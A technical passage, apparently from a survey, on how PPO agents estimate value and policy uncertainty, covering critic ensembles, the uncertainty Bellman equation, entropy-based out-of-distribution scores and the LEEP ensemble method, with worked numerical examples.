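It calls the variance of the target aleatoric uncertainty, and the squared distance between the prediction and the target's mean epistemic uncertainty. In the first row of the table, a critic that predicts 10 has a squared error of 100 on every attempt, even though 10 is the best possible prediction. A large loss or temporal-difference residual is therefore poor evidence that the critic lacks data.

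### Why a PPO critic can be wrong

A critic that matches the mean of its targets can still be wrong about a state's value, because the targets may be biased. PPO has at least three sources of error.

The critic is trained on few independent returns. If the returns from a state have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 4 of them typically differs from the true value by about 5, and the average of 100 by about 1. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a batch of 2,048 steps holds only about two of them, and the steps within an episode share most of their later rewards. The critic can pool data from similar states, but this helps only if those states have similar values.

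The targets also depend partly on the critic's earlier predictions. Suppose the old critic overestimates every state by the same amount $b$. With targets of the form $V_{\text{old}}(s_t)+\hat A_t$, and far from the end of the segment and the episode, the targets are too high by

$$b\,\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, this is 83% of $b$. A new critic that fits its targets perfectly therefore keeps most of the old error, and about 16% remains after ten such iterations. If a segment stops mid-episode, its last target contains 99% of the error.

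Finally, the policy changes while the critic learns. Suppose the critic has learned the correct value of 8 for the fork, and the actor then raises the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.6. The fork's value is now 8.4, but the critic's estimate is still 8, the value under the policy that gathered the data.

A larger batch reduces the sampling error but does little to reduce errors carried over from the previous critic or caused by the critic's lag behind the policy. Comparing several critics may not reveal those errors. If all of them train on targets from the same old critic, its error carries over to each of them, and their estimates can be similar but wrong.

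### How close PPO critics come to true values

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured these errors in PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization. They trained agents to control a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid, with 2,048 steps per iteration and 10 epochs of critic training. They then compared the critic's predictions on held-out data with both its training targets and returns.

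On held-out data, the critics' relative error was small against their training targets but about 50% against returns. On the training data, both errors were small. The critics evidently solved the supervised learning problem PPO trains them on, but they did not learn the true value function.

Part of the 50% error may come from randomness in the returns. Ilyas and colleagues describe the figure both as an error on returns and as a distance from the true value. If they compared each prediction with a single observed return, even a perfect critic would have shown some error. In another test, which avoids this problem, they fitted a much better value function to 5 million state-action pairs from the current policy and used it in place of the critic when computing PPO's gradient. The gradient estimates varied far less than with the agent's own critic, so the critic was missing information about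 values that more data could supply.

Even an inaccurate critic is useful. Agents trained without one earned just over a tenth of the reward of agents trained with one. The critic's main role in PPO is to reduce noise in the gradient, and a rough value estimate can partly do this.

Marchesini and Amato (2023) later reported the same weakness in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, finding that value networks get stuck in local optima and fit the actual returns poorly. They searched among perturbed copies of the critic for one that fitted better, which raised the agents' returns on common continuous-control tasks without extra interaction with the environment.

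These experiments used unaltered environments, so a PPO critic can be badly wrong even in states that count as in-distribution. A detector that measured critic error perfectly would therefore flag some familiar states.

### The standard deviation of several critics

Since the true value is unavailable when the agent acts, value uncertainty has to come from something the agent can compute. Bykovets and colleagues use the standard deviation of the predictions of $k$ critics,

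$$U_{\text{value}}(s) = \mathrm{std}\big(\{V^1(s), V^2(s), \dots, V^k(s)\}\big),$$

with $k=4$ in their main experiments. If the four critics predict 9, 10, 10 and 11, the score is 0.7. If they predict 2, 10, 13 and 15, the average is still 10 but the score is about 5.

The score estimates the square root of the epistemic term in the law of total variance. Each critic predicts an average return, so the randomness of individual returns does not enter the formula directly. Bykovets and colleagues propose the score as a proxy for how often the agent visits a state. The reasoning, as with classifiers, is that the critics' predictions should agree where plenty of data constrains them and can differ elsewhere.

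The quality of the estimate depends on what makes the critics differ. Suppose the critics store a separate number for every state and train on the same data. After one visit to a state, with a return of 20, they could all predict 20 and have a score of zero, even though one return is weak evidence of the average. If each critic trained on a different random sample of the data, their disagreement would reflect the shortage of returns. Critics that train on the same data can differ only through their weights, masks or order of training, and the effect of these differences depends as much on the networks as on the data.

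Luis and colleagues cite a result by Fellows and colleagues on bootstrapped targets, which are training targets built from a method's own predictions. Fellows and colleagues showed that Bayesian methods that train on such targets without a model of the environment infer a distribution over Bellman operators. A Bellman operator is the rule that computes a state's value from the values of the states that follow. Uncertainty about this one-step rule covers less than uncertainty about the value, which also depends on every later step.

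When rewards are sparse, critics may also agree because the agent has not yet found any reward. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found that larger ensembles did not always help on a pendulum task with sparse rewards. They suggest that this was because most of the value functions predicted values close to zero.

An observation by Bykovets and colleagues suggests that the score doesn't simply measure how often the agent has visited a state. Value uncertainty was high when their simulated four-legged robot, Ant, had its feet off the ground, including at the start of an episode, when the simulator drops it into place. The agent had been through this many times, since it happens in every episode. The opening steps are only a small share of the training data when episodes are long, which may explain some of the uncertainty. But Bykovets and colleagues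 interpret the score here as a measure of physical instability.

### Exact critics that disagree

Using the law of total variance here assumes a fixed policy, so the critics must all estimate the value of the same policy. Separately trained PPO agents break this condition. Suppose agent A always goes left at the fork and earns 10, while agent B always goes right and earns 6. Their critics correctly predict 10 and 6, but the predictions have a standard deviation of 2 because the policies differ.

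A standard deviation of 2 can arise at this fork in three ways:

| Situation | What varies | Would more data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| One policy goes left or right with equal probability | Its returns, 10 or 6 | No |
| Two critics predict 10 and 6 for the same policy | Estimates of one value | Yes |
| Agent A goes left, agent B goes right, and both critics are exact | The values of two policies | No |

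Only the middle row describes value uncertainty. In the last row, both agents have plenty of experience with the state, and their critics' value estimates would still differ after a million more episodes.

The opposite problem arises further along, on the left path, where A's critic has plenty of data and B's has little or none. The critics may disagree there only because B's lacks data. If A is the agent that will act, the score then overstates the uncertainty that matters.

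Bykovets and colleagues tried such independent ensembles by training PPO agents from different random seeds and combining them only afterwards, as one would with classifiers. But each agent learned from data it had gathered itself, whereas classifiers in an ensemble learn from the same dataset. The agents' policies and value predictions differed greatly, and disagreement between their critics detected unfamiliar states worse than chance.

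The remedy was to synchronize the sub-models. Each sub-model chooses the actions in its own share of the parallel environments, but all of them train on the pooled transitions. If the targets are observed returns and A and B each supply half the data, both critics now learn a value of 8 for the fork, given enough data. That is the value of a mixture of the two policies, and neither agent would earn it alone. Pooling gives the critics a common target, but it also means that each actor trains partly on another actor's data.

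One could avoid both problems by freezing a single actor, collecting new episodes with it and fitting several critics to different samples of those episodes. Any disagreement between the critics would then be about the value of the same policy. This would require extra data after training, and it would measure the uncertainty of the new critics, which can be lower than that of the critic used during PPO training.

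### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Ensembles estimate value uncertainty by training several networks and comparing them. It can also be calculated from what the agent knows about each step. An ordinary Bellman equation builds a state's value out of the next reward and the values of the states that follow. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed that a bound on the variance of the value obeys a similar equation:

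$$W(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s',a').$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the possible transition probabilities, and $\nu$ is the local uncertainty from not knowing the immediate reward and next state well. The discount is $\gamma^2$ because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. The solution $W$ is never smaller than the true epistemic variance of $Q^\pi(s,a)$.

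The local uncertainty falls as the agent gathers experience. Under standard assumptions about the prior, O'Donoghue and colleagues show that

$$\nu(s,a) \le \frac{\sigma_r^2 + Q_{\max}^2\,N}{n(s,a)},$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the reward, $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible action value, $N$ is the number of possible next states and $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken $a$ in $s$. A hundred times as many visits lowers this bound by a factor of a hundred.

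The equation adds variances because standard deviations do not add in the same way. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one uncertain reward with an action that leads to a chain of ten smaller uncertain rewards with the same total uncertainty. An exploration bonus that sums the standard deviations along the chain makes the second action look $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as uncertain as the first. An agent with this bonus took much longer to discover that the first action was better.

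Because uncertainty carries backwards from later states, a familiar state can still have an uncertain value. Suppose the agent knows for certain that a hallway's rewards are zero and that it leads to a well-known room 90% of the time and to a poorly known room 10% of the time. If the value of the poorly known room has a variance of 25 and there is no discounting, the equation gives the hallway an uncertainty of $0.1 \times 25 = 2.5$.

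That 2.5 is also ten times too high. The hallway's value is 0.9 times the value of one room plus 0.1 times the value of the other, so its true variance is $0.1^2 \times 25 = 0.25$. The equation gives 2.5 because it averages the two rooms' variances instead of computing the variance of the rooms' average value.

Luis and colleagues corrected this. Their equation gives the epistemic variance of the value exactly:

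$$U(s) = \gamma^2\Big(u(s) + \mathbb E_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\big[U(s')\big]\Big),$$

$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb E_{p}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[V^{\pi,p}(s')\big]\Big].$$

$\bar V$ is the average value over all possible environments. The local term $u$ is the total variance of the next state's average value minus the part due to chance in the environment and the policy. It can be negative, as in the hallway, where it is −2.25, and adding the 2.5 from the rooms gives the correct 0.25. In their own example, Luis and colleagues found that a tighter 2020 bound by Zhou and colleagues was still about 36% too high. That bound matches the correct value when the environment and the policy are both deterministic, so the correction matters most for an agent that samples its actions, as PPO does in training.

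Both equations assume that the agent never returns to the same state within an episode, which holds if the state includes the time step. The exact version also assumes that learning about one state's transitions provides no information about another's. Neural networks violate that assumption because they generalize across states. Luis and colleagues therefore kept the local terms from going negative in most of their experiments, which turns the exact variance back into an upper bound, though a tighter one than before.

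The equations guided exploration well despite such violations. O'Donoghue and colleagues added their equation to a deep Q-network and improved its score on 51 of 57 Atari games. They called the method a heuristic because the theory's assumptions no longer held. Luis and colleagues compared their equation with the plain variance across an ensemble of value functions. The plain variance was usually larger, which led the agent to explore too much, and it depended more on the size of the ensemble.

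Standard PPO lacks most of what these calculations need. They start from a distribution over possible environments, which Luis and colleagues approximated with several networks that each predict the next state and reward. Standard PPO learns no such model. The equations also evaluate a fixed policy, but PPO keeps changing its policy. According to Luis and colleagues, however, Zhou and colleagues paired their bound with a PPO agent that did learn a model. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) also builds on the uncertainty Bellman equation.

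Knowledge of an environment's transitions remains valid when the policy changes, so visits from early in training still lower $W$ and $U$. But PPO's critic learns the returns of recent policies, and its network can lose accuracy in states that the agent has stopped visiting. The equations could therefore give low uncertainty for a state that the agent visited early in training, even if the critic now predicts its value poorly.

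### Four criteria, tested on deep Q-networks

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) sets out four criteria for how the two kinds of uncertainty should behave if a method separates them, two for training and two for testing. Some of the criteria involve an agent that draws one sample from either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty about each action's return, then takes the action with the highest sample.

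| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls as the agent trains longer in one environment | Only the evidential network met it |
| Epistemic sampling learns from less data than aleatoric sampling | Dropout, ensembles and the evidential network met it |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | Deep kernel learning and the evidential network met it |
| Epistemic sampling performs better than aleatoric sampling in altered environments | Epistemic sampling earned more under all types of alteration |

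The four methods tested were dropout, ensembles, deep kernel learning and an evidential network. In dropout and ensembles, every sub-model $k$ predicts both a mean return $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$. The variance of the means measures epistemic uncertainty, as in the critic score, and the average of the spreads measures aleatoric uncertainty. A normal PPO critic has no output for the spread. Deep kernel learning feeds a network's features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its reference points. It gives a single uncertainty estimate and doesn't separate the two kinds. The evidential network estimates how much training data lies near the current state's features and relies on a vague prior where there is little.

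Charpentier and colleagues built all four methods into deep Q-networks and tested them on balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft, with five random seeds each. For the third criterion, they replaced the state with random noise at every step and used each method's epistemic uncertainty as the OOD score. Dropout and ensembles did poorly even with 80 samples or networks. The uncertainty from both methods also rose or failed to settle during training, so it did not track how much the agent had learned.

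These results only partly apply to PPO. A deep Q-network estimates the value of acting optimally, which is the same for every agent on a task. The networks in its ensemble therefore share a target, so the fork with agents A and B poses no problem in principle. The ensembles still failed to detect pure noise, which suggests that a shared target is not enough to make disagreement a reliable signal. Charpentier and colleagues say one could adapt the four methods to PPO but did not test this.

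The successes also need to be interpreted with care. Random noise is an easy case because it lacks even the regularity of one state leading to the next. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network are proven to have high uncertainty far from the training data, but only as inputs grow without limit. This guarantee does not apply to a robot on a slippery floor, because its joint angles and speeds are ordinary. Changes to the actions were the hardest case for all four methods, and none has a guarantee for them.

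The first criterion would need rewording for PPO. A longer-trained agent has seen more of its environment, but if it has just switched to a new route, its critic may have little data on the values that now matter. Value uncertainty could then rise for good reason. A fairer criterion would require it to fall with training only while the policy stays the same.

### Aleatoric or epistemic?

Charpentier and colleagues follow the usual view and use OOD detection to test epistemic uncertainty, while Bykovets and colleagues link OOD detection mostly to aleatoric uncertainty. The choice between these views determines whether a detector should measure the spread of the returns or uncertainty about their average.

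The definitions support the epistemic view. If a robot critic's value estimates are uncertain for walking under stronger gravity, a few thousand steps in those conditions would improve them. The limiting case in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also supports this view, because all the variance is epistemic for a state with no relevant data.

The score that Bykovets and colleagues use also fits the epistemic reading better. It compares critics' predictions of the average return, so it would be zero if all the critics predicted that average correctly, however random the return itself was. Bykovets and colleagues propose that the score tracks how often the agent visits a state, which makes sense only if the score falls with more data.

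Their weaker claim, that one can read their measures as total uncertainty, is more defensible because randomness makes an average harder to learn. Suppose each critic averages its own independent sample of returns from a state. In a familiar but unstable state, where the returns have a standard deviation of 10, critics with 25 returns each will disagree by about 2. Critics with only one return each from a rarely visited but calm state, where the standard deviation is 1, will disagree by about 1, so the familiar state gets the higher score. A similar effect may explain Ant's high scores in mid-air, although Bykovets and colleagues did not test this.

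More data would reduce the critics' disagreement in both states, so the disagreement is epistemic in both. But a detector of unfamiliar states that relied on it would rank the two in the wrong order. Such a detector can also fail without noise. A robot falling in a new way is in an unfamiliar state, but its critics can agree that little reward is left to come if they have all learned that falling ends the episode.

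## What uncertainty about the action means

PPO trains an actor's action probabilities to maximize return, not to match how often each action is right, so they differ from a classifier's confidence in its labels. Suppose going left earns a reward of 1 in 60% of episodes, going right earns 1 in the other 40%, and nothing in the state distinguishes the two kinds of episode. A classifier trained to predict the rewarded side will settle on 60% for left, since its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies. Under PPO, left earns 0.6 on average and right earns 0.4, so without an entropy bonus the probability of left keeps rising towards 100%, even though left is wrong in 40% of episodes.

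### Why a random policy may not be an uncertain one

Sedlmeier and colleagues nevertheless proposed policy entropy as an OOD score. They assumed that optimal behaviour is mostly non-random, so training has to lower the entropy in states the agent meets. If every familiar state had lower entropy than every unfamiliar one, a threshold could separate the two perfectly. They expected some overlap in practice, and the entropy of their fully trained agents did not reliably detect OOD states.

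The hypothesis holds only if entropy is low in familiar states and higher elsewhere. PPO doesn't train the actor on unfamiliar states, so nothing forces the entropy there to be high. Entropy can also stay high in familiar states for several reasons.

One reason is that several actions may be equally good. A robot facing a pillar with the same amount of room on either side can choose a side at random without losing anything, even if it has been there many times. Without an entropy bonus, PPO doesn't consistently favor any split between the two sides, so one training run may end at 50/50 and another at 95/5. Bykovets and colleagues give the example of the simulated robot Ant with its feet off the ground, where all actions can be equally reasonable or equally useless.

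Different actions may also do the same thing. Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, offers 15 actions in every game. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, counted only 4 to 11 with distinct effects, depending on the game. In the game Miner, three of the actions move left. An actor that is certain to go left but divides its probability evenly among those three has an entropy of 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Across eight games, between 32% and 66% of the PPO agents' entropy came from such duplicates.

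The entropy bonus adds randomness that more data will not remove. In a one-step problem where action $a$ earns $r_a$, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus $c$ times the entropy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{r_a/c}}{\sum_b e^{r_b/c}}.$$

If the two actions earn 1 and 0, an entropy coefficient of $c=1$ gives the better action a probability of 73% and the policy an entropy of 0.58. At $c=0.1$, the probability is 99.995% and the entropy is about 0.0005. The entropies differ even though both agents have exact estimates of what each action earns. Bykovets and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.2 for the Atari game Seaquest and 0.01 for their three other Atari games, so a given entropy may not mean the same thing in different games.

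For continuous actions, the common state-independent spread, which Bykovets and colleagues also use, gives a single policy the same entropy in every state. Entropy therefore cannot distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

### Five ways to score policy uncertainty

With several sub-models, a score can use their average, their disagreement or both. Let $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^k$ be the policies of $k$ sub-models, let $\bar\pi$ be their average, and let $z^h_a$ be the logit that sub-model $h$ gives to action $a$, out of $N$ actions. The pairwise score below also needs the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$ and is zero when they are identical:

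$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | $1-\max_a \bar\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| Entropy of the average | $H(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s))$ |
| Standard deviation of outputs | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_a \mathrm{std}(z^1_a,\dots,z^k_a)$ |
| Pairwise divergence | $\max_{i,j}\ \frac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^i\Vert\pi^j)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^j\Vert\pi^i)\big]$ |
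| Mutual information | $H(\bar\pi)-\frac1k\sum_h H(\pi^h)$ |

Mutual information is the same quantity that distinguished the unfamiliar script from the sloppy digit in supervised learning. For continuous actions, the standard deviation measures the spread of the Gaussian means instead of the logits.

The scores can differ sharply even with two sub-models and two actions:

| Policies of the two sub-models | Logits | Maximum probability | Entropy | Standard deviation | Pairwise divergence | Mutual information |
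|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (0.5, 0.5) | Both (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (2.2, 0) and (0, 2.2) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.1 | 1.76 | 0.368 |
| Both (0.88, 0.12) | (2, 0) and (5, 3) | 0.12 | 0.365 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

As with the digit and the script, the indifferent pair and the opposed pair have the same maximum probability and entropy, but mutual information is 0 for the indifferent pair and 0.368 for the opposed pair. Bykovets and colleagues rejected maximum probability and entropy as main scores for related reasons: equally good actions and the entropy bonus can both spread probability across actions. They relied on the standard deviation instead.

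The last row shows a flaw in that choice. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two policies are identical, but the standard deviation of their logits is higher than for the pair whose most likely actions are opposite. PPO's loss uses only the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the added constant, and separate networks can end up with different constants.

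Subtracting each sub-model's average logit removes the constant, so (2, 0) and (5, 3) both become (1, −1) and the score falls to zero. But the centred score can still be higher when sub-models agree than when they disagree. Logits of (10, 0) and (5, 0) give the first action probabilities of 99.995% and 99.3%, a difference that barely affects what the agent does, yet they score 1.25. Logits of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) favour opposite actions and score only 0.25. A score based on probabilities avoids both errors. Bykovets and colleagues define the discrete score with logits in their main text but describe it as the standard deviation of action probabilities in an appendix, so it is unclear which version produced their Atari results.

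The same appendix tests the pairwise divergence and calls it the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The formula is really a symmetrized KL divergence: it averages the KL divergence in both directions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with their average,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

and for two sub-models it equals the mutual information. It can never exceed 0.693, whereas the symmetrized KL divergence has no upper limit. If the opposed sub-models become surer of themselves, at (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises from 0.368 to 0.685, but the symmetrized KL divergence rises from 1.76 to 6.89. Anyone who reimplements the score from its name alone will get different numbers.

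Taking the maximum over pairs also makes the score sensitive to a single sub-model that disagrees with the rest. If three sub-models output action probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and one outputs (0.1, 0.9), the pairwise score is 1.76, the same as for an even split. The mutual information is 0.286, compared with 0.368 for an even split. Bykovets and colleagues nevertheless found that the pairwise score and the standard deviation gave similar results in every environment they tried.

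The symmetrized KL divergence has a simple form for Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Bykovets and colleagues use half the plain distance between the means. This ranks states in the same order if $\sigma$ is the same in every state. The distance can overstate the difference in behaviour. For example, if the simulator caps every motor command at 1, means of 3 and 5 both produce full power almost every time.

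An ensemble of such Gaussians also makes entropy vary between states. The average of two Gaussians with different means is wider than either alone, so its entropy rises as the means move apart. Since each Gaussian's own entropy is fixed, the entropy of the average and the mutual information differ only by a constant and rank states identically.

Disagreement between sub-models can also be high when several actions are equally good. If one sub-model always passes the pillar on the left and another always passes it on the right, their mutual information is 0.693, the highest possible for two sub-models, even though neither has anything left to learn about the pillar. Independently trained PPO agents are prone to this because each settles on its own choice among equally good actions. Combining their actions can also fail, since steering halfway between left and right leads into the pillar.

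### When randomness is the right response

Acting randomly can be the best way to handle uncertainty. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* for agents that train in a limited set of situations and then face new ones. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters, either by looking through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or by reading a map. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so using the map earns more reward there. In a new zoo it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, which makes the windows the better choice. Although the map shows exactly where the otters are, a robot that can't read it reliably is in the same position as one without a complete map.

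Their formal version is the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. Here the hidden part is the environment itself. Let $\mathcal D$ be the training data and $P(m\mid\mathcal D)$ the probability of each environment $m$ given that data. Each episode draws one environment and keeps it to the end, while the agent sees only the ordinary state. The policy's expected return is

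$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{m\sim P(m\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J_m(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_m(\pi)$ is its return in environment $m$. If the probabilities rest on a correct prior, this is exactly the return to expect at test time. The same distribution over environments defined the epistemic part of value uncertainty, but here the question is which single policy does best across them all.

Ghosh and colleagues built a small test from pictures of clothing. The agent must name the item in each picture. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right or has made 20 attempts. They trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it was either right on the first guess or repeated the same mistake until it ran out of attempts. A variant that guessed at random after a first failure did better, as did an agent that tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All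 three had performed equally well in training.

The best policy depends on whether the agent remembers its earlier guesses. With memory, it should eliminate labels one by one. Without memory, and with no discounting, it should choose each label $y$ for a picture $x$ at random with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\sqrt{p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)}.$$

Suppose only two labels are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%:

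| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier label, up to 20 times | 4.0 |
| Guess each label half the time | 1.0 |
| Guess them 80% and 20% of the time | 1.0 |
| Guess them 67% and 33% of the time (the square-root rule) | 0.8 |
| Guess the likelier label, then the other (needs memory) | 0.2 |

If the agent had only one guess, it would do best to always choose the more likely label, as in ordinary classification. Choosing randomly helps because the agent has several attempts and can't remember which ones failed. The same is true of a PPO actor without memory whenever a mistake leaves it in the same state.

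Keshari's PPO experiments show how much this can matter. Each trained agent played new Procgen levels twice, once sampling its actions and once always taking the most probable one. A separate player chose its actions uniformly at random.

| Game | Agent's entropy (maximum 2.71) | Return when sampling | Return with the most probable action | Return of random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 2.08 | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
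| Miner | 2.09 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 2.57 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |

The Miner agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled actions, but less than random play when they always took the most probable one. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action can repeat a failing path that a random player would eventually leave. Duplicate actions could also have contributed, since a behaviour whose probability is split across three actions can lose to a less likely one. But adding up the probabilities of duplicates before choosing did not raise returns in Miner or Heist. The agents had trained for only 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million, and in Heist the most probable action did worse than random play even on training levels, so unfamiliarity cannot explain all of the benefit of sampling. Fruitbot and Miner agents also had almost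 the same entropy, although sampling hurt in Fruitbot and helped in Miner.

### Why an entropy bonus is a poor substitute

A larger entropy bonus can provide the right randomness in special cases. In one guessing problem, Ghosh and colleagues show that the bonus produces exactly the square-root rule for one particular set of beliefs. In general, however, the best policy is random in some states and deterministic in others, and a bonus that doesn't depend on what the agent knows encourages randomness in both.

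Their proof uses a tree of left-right choices. The goal is at either the far left or the far right, with equal probability, and any other endpoint sends the agent back to the top. Without memory, the best policy picks a direction at random at the top and keeps to it, which reaches the goal in half of its attempts. With ten choices, a uniformly random policy succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. A policy that never gives an action more than 90% probability succeeds in at most 19% of attempts, averaged over the two possible goals, because it can stray at any of the nine choices after the first. A deterministic policy that always goes left reaches a goal on the far left every time but never reaches one on the far right.

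The tree also shows why entropy is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, even in an ideal actor. The best policy has an entropy of 0.693 at the top and zero at every later choice on its path, yet the agent has no more information about where the goal is after the first turn than before it.

In a second proof, an agent is maximally uncertain about its environment but should not randomize. It has three actions and is equally likely to be in environment A or B. The first action gives a reward of 1 in A and −2 in B, the second gives −2 in A and 1 in B, and staying put always gives 0. Either risky action has an average reward of −0.5, so the best policy always stays put and has zero entropy. Two sub-models, each trained in one of the environments, would disagree completely, which correctly signals that the agent does not know which environment it is in. But each would choose an action that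 loses reward on average, and averaging their choices would not fix this. The agent would need another way to select staying put, such as a backup policy.

### Linked ensembles of PPO agents

Ghosh and colleagues turned their argument into an algorithm called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). It trains four PPO agents, each on its own random resample of the training levels, which stands in for one possible environment. It then combines them by taking the highest probability that any agent gives to each action and rescaling:

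$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}\max_i\pi_i(b\mid s)}.$$

If three agents give two actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and a fourth gives them (0.1, 0.9), the average policy is (0.7, 0.3), but LEEP's combined policy is (0.5, 0.5). An action remains likely under LEEP if even one agent gives it a high probability. If all four agents give (0.9, 0.1), the combined policy is also (0.9, 0.1). So it is random where the agents disagree, an effect that an ordinary entropy bonus cannot produce.

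Each agent also pays a penalty during training for departing from the combined policy,

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

with $\alpha=1$ in the experiments. This discourages arbitrary differences of habit, such as which side of a pillar to pass. The penalty applies only in states that the agent visits during training, so the agents remain free to disagree elsewhere. Bykovets and colleagues, who were after a detector, kept their sub-models together in another way, by training them all on pooled transitions.

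The test used 200 training levels in each of four Procgen games where earlier agents had generalized badly. Averaged over five random seeds, LEEP earned clearly higher returns on new levels than PPO with an entropy bonus in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO and varied less between seeds. When Ghosh and colleagues cut the Maze training set to 50 levels, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

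In ablations on Maze, an ensemble without the penalty linking the agents did better than a single PPO agent but worse than LEEP. Combining the agents by averaging did worse than taking the maximum. So both the penalty and the use of the maximum contributed to LEEP's result.

Later results on the full suite of 16 games were much less favourable. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, compared LEEP with plain PPO after 25 million training steps. LEEP scored higher on new levels in only three games: Maze (6.6 against 5.6), Heist (4.5 against 2.4) and BigFish (4.9 against 2.9). It scored lower in the other 13, including Dodgeball and Miner (1.1 against 7.8). LEEP also did badly on Miner's training levels, scoring 1.9 against PPO's 11.3, so poor generalization is not the main explanation for its low score on new levels. LEEP splits the same number of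 steps as PPO among four agents, which may have left each with too little practice.

Zisselman and colleagues also questioned whether random actions are the best response to disagreement. They trained ten PPO policies without a penalty, and their agent takes an action when enough of the policies choose it. Otherwise it switches for a few steps to a separate policy trained to visit as many different states as possible. The agent scored 8.3 in Maze and 7.4 in Heist, well above LEEP in both. They add that exploring at test time needs safeguards wherever a wrong action could be disastrous.

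### Four combinations of value and policy uncertainty

Value uncertainty and policy uncertainty can occur separately because the actor's choice depends only on the differences between actions, while the critic has to predict the return itself. Suppose a delivery robot has two sub-models, each with a critic and an actor. The critics' standard deviation measures value uncertainty, and the actors' mutual information measures policy uncertainty.

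| State | Critics' predictions | Actors' main action | Value uncertainty | Policy uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor it uses every day | 10 and 10 | Forward 98%, forward 98% | Low (0) | Low (0) |
| A pillar with equal room on both sides | 10 and 10 | Left 95%, right 95% | Low (0) | High (0.49) |
| A lift that opens onto a floor it has never visited | 3 and 15 | Forward 98%, forward 98% | High (6) | Low (0) |
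| A junction on that floor | 3 and 15 | Left 95%, right 95% | High (6) | High (0.49) |

In the corridor the sub-models agree, so the robot can carry on, unless they agree only because they share an error or are nearly identical copies of one network.

The robot should pick a side at the pillar and keep to it, since a call for help would waste someone's time. But the same pair of scores can also occur when the robot is in real danger. If it begins to tip over in an unfamiliar way, its critics may all predict little remaining reward while its actors output opposite corrections. Whether the pillar counts as uncertain also depends on which score is used. If both actors gave left and right 50% each there, mutual information would be zero, but entropy would still be 0.693.

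The lift has only one exit, so the actors agree on the action whatever lies beyond it. A detector that used only policy uncertainty would give no warning before the robot rolled onto the new floor. The critics' disagreement doesn't change which way to drive, but it matters if the robot can stay in the lift and call someone.

At the junction, the robot is uncertain about both which way to turn and how good each turn would be. It can reasonably try one and then the other if a wrong turn only wastes time, but it should stop and ask if one of them might lead to a staircase.

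## The controlled comparison of dropout, masks and ensembles in PPO

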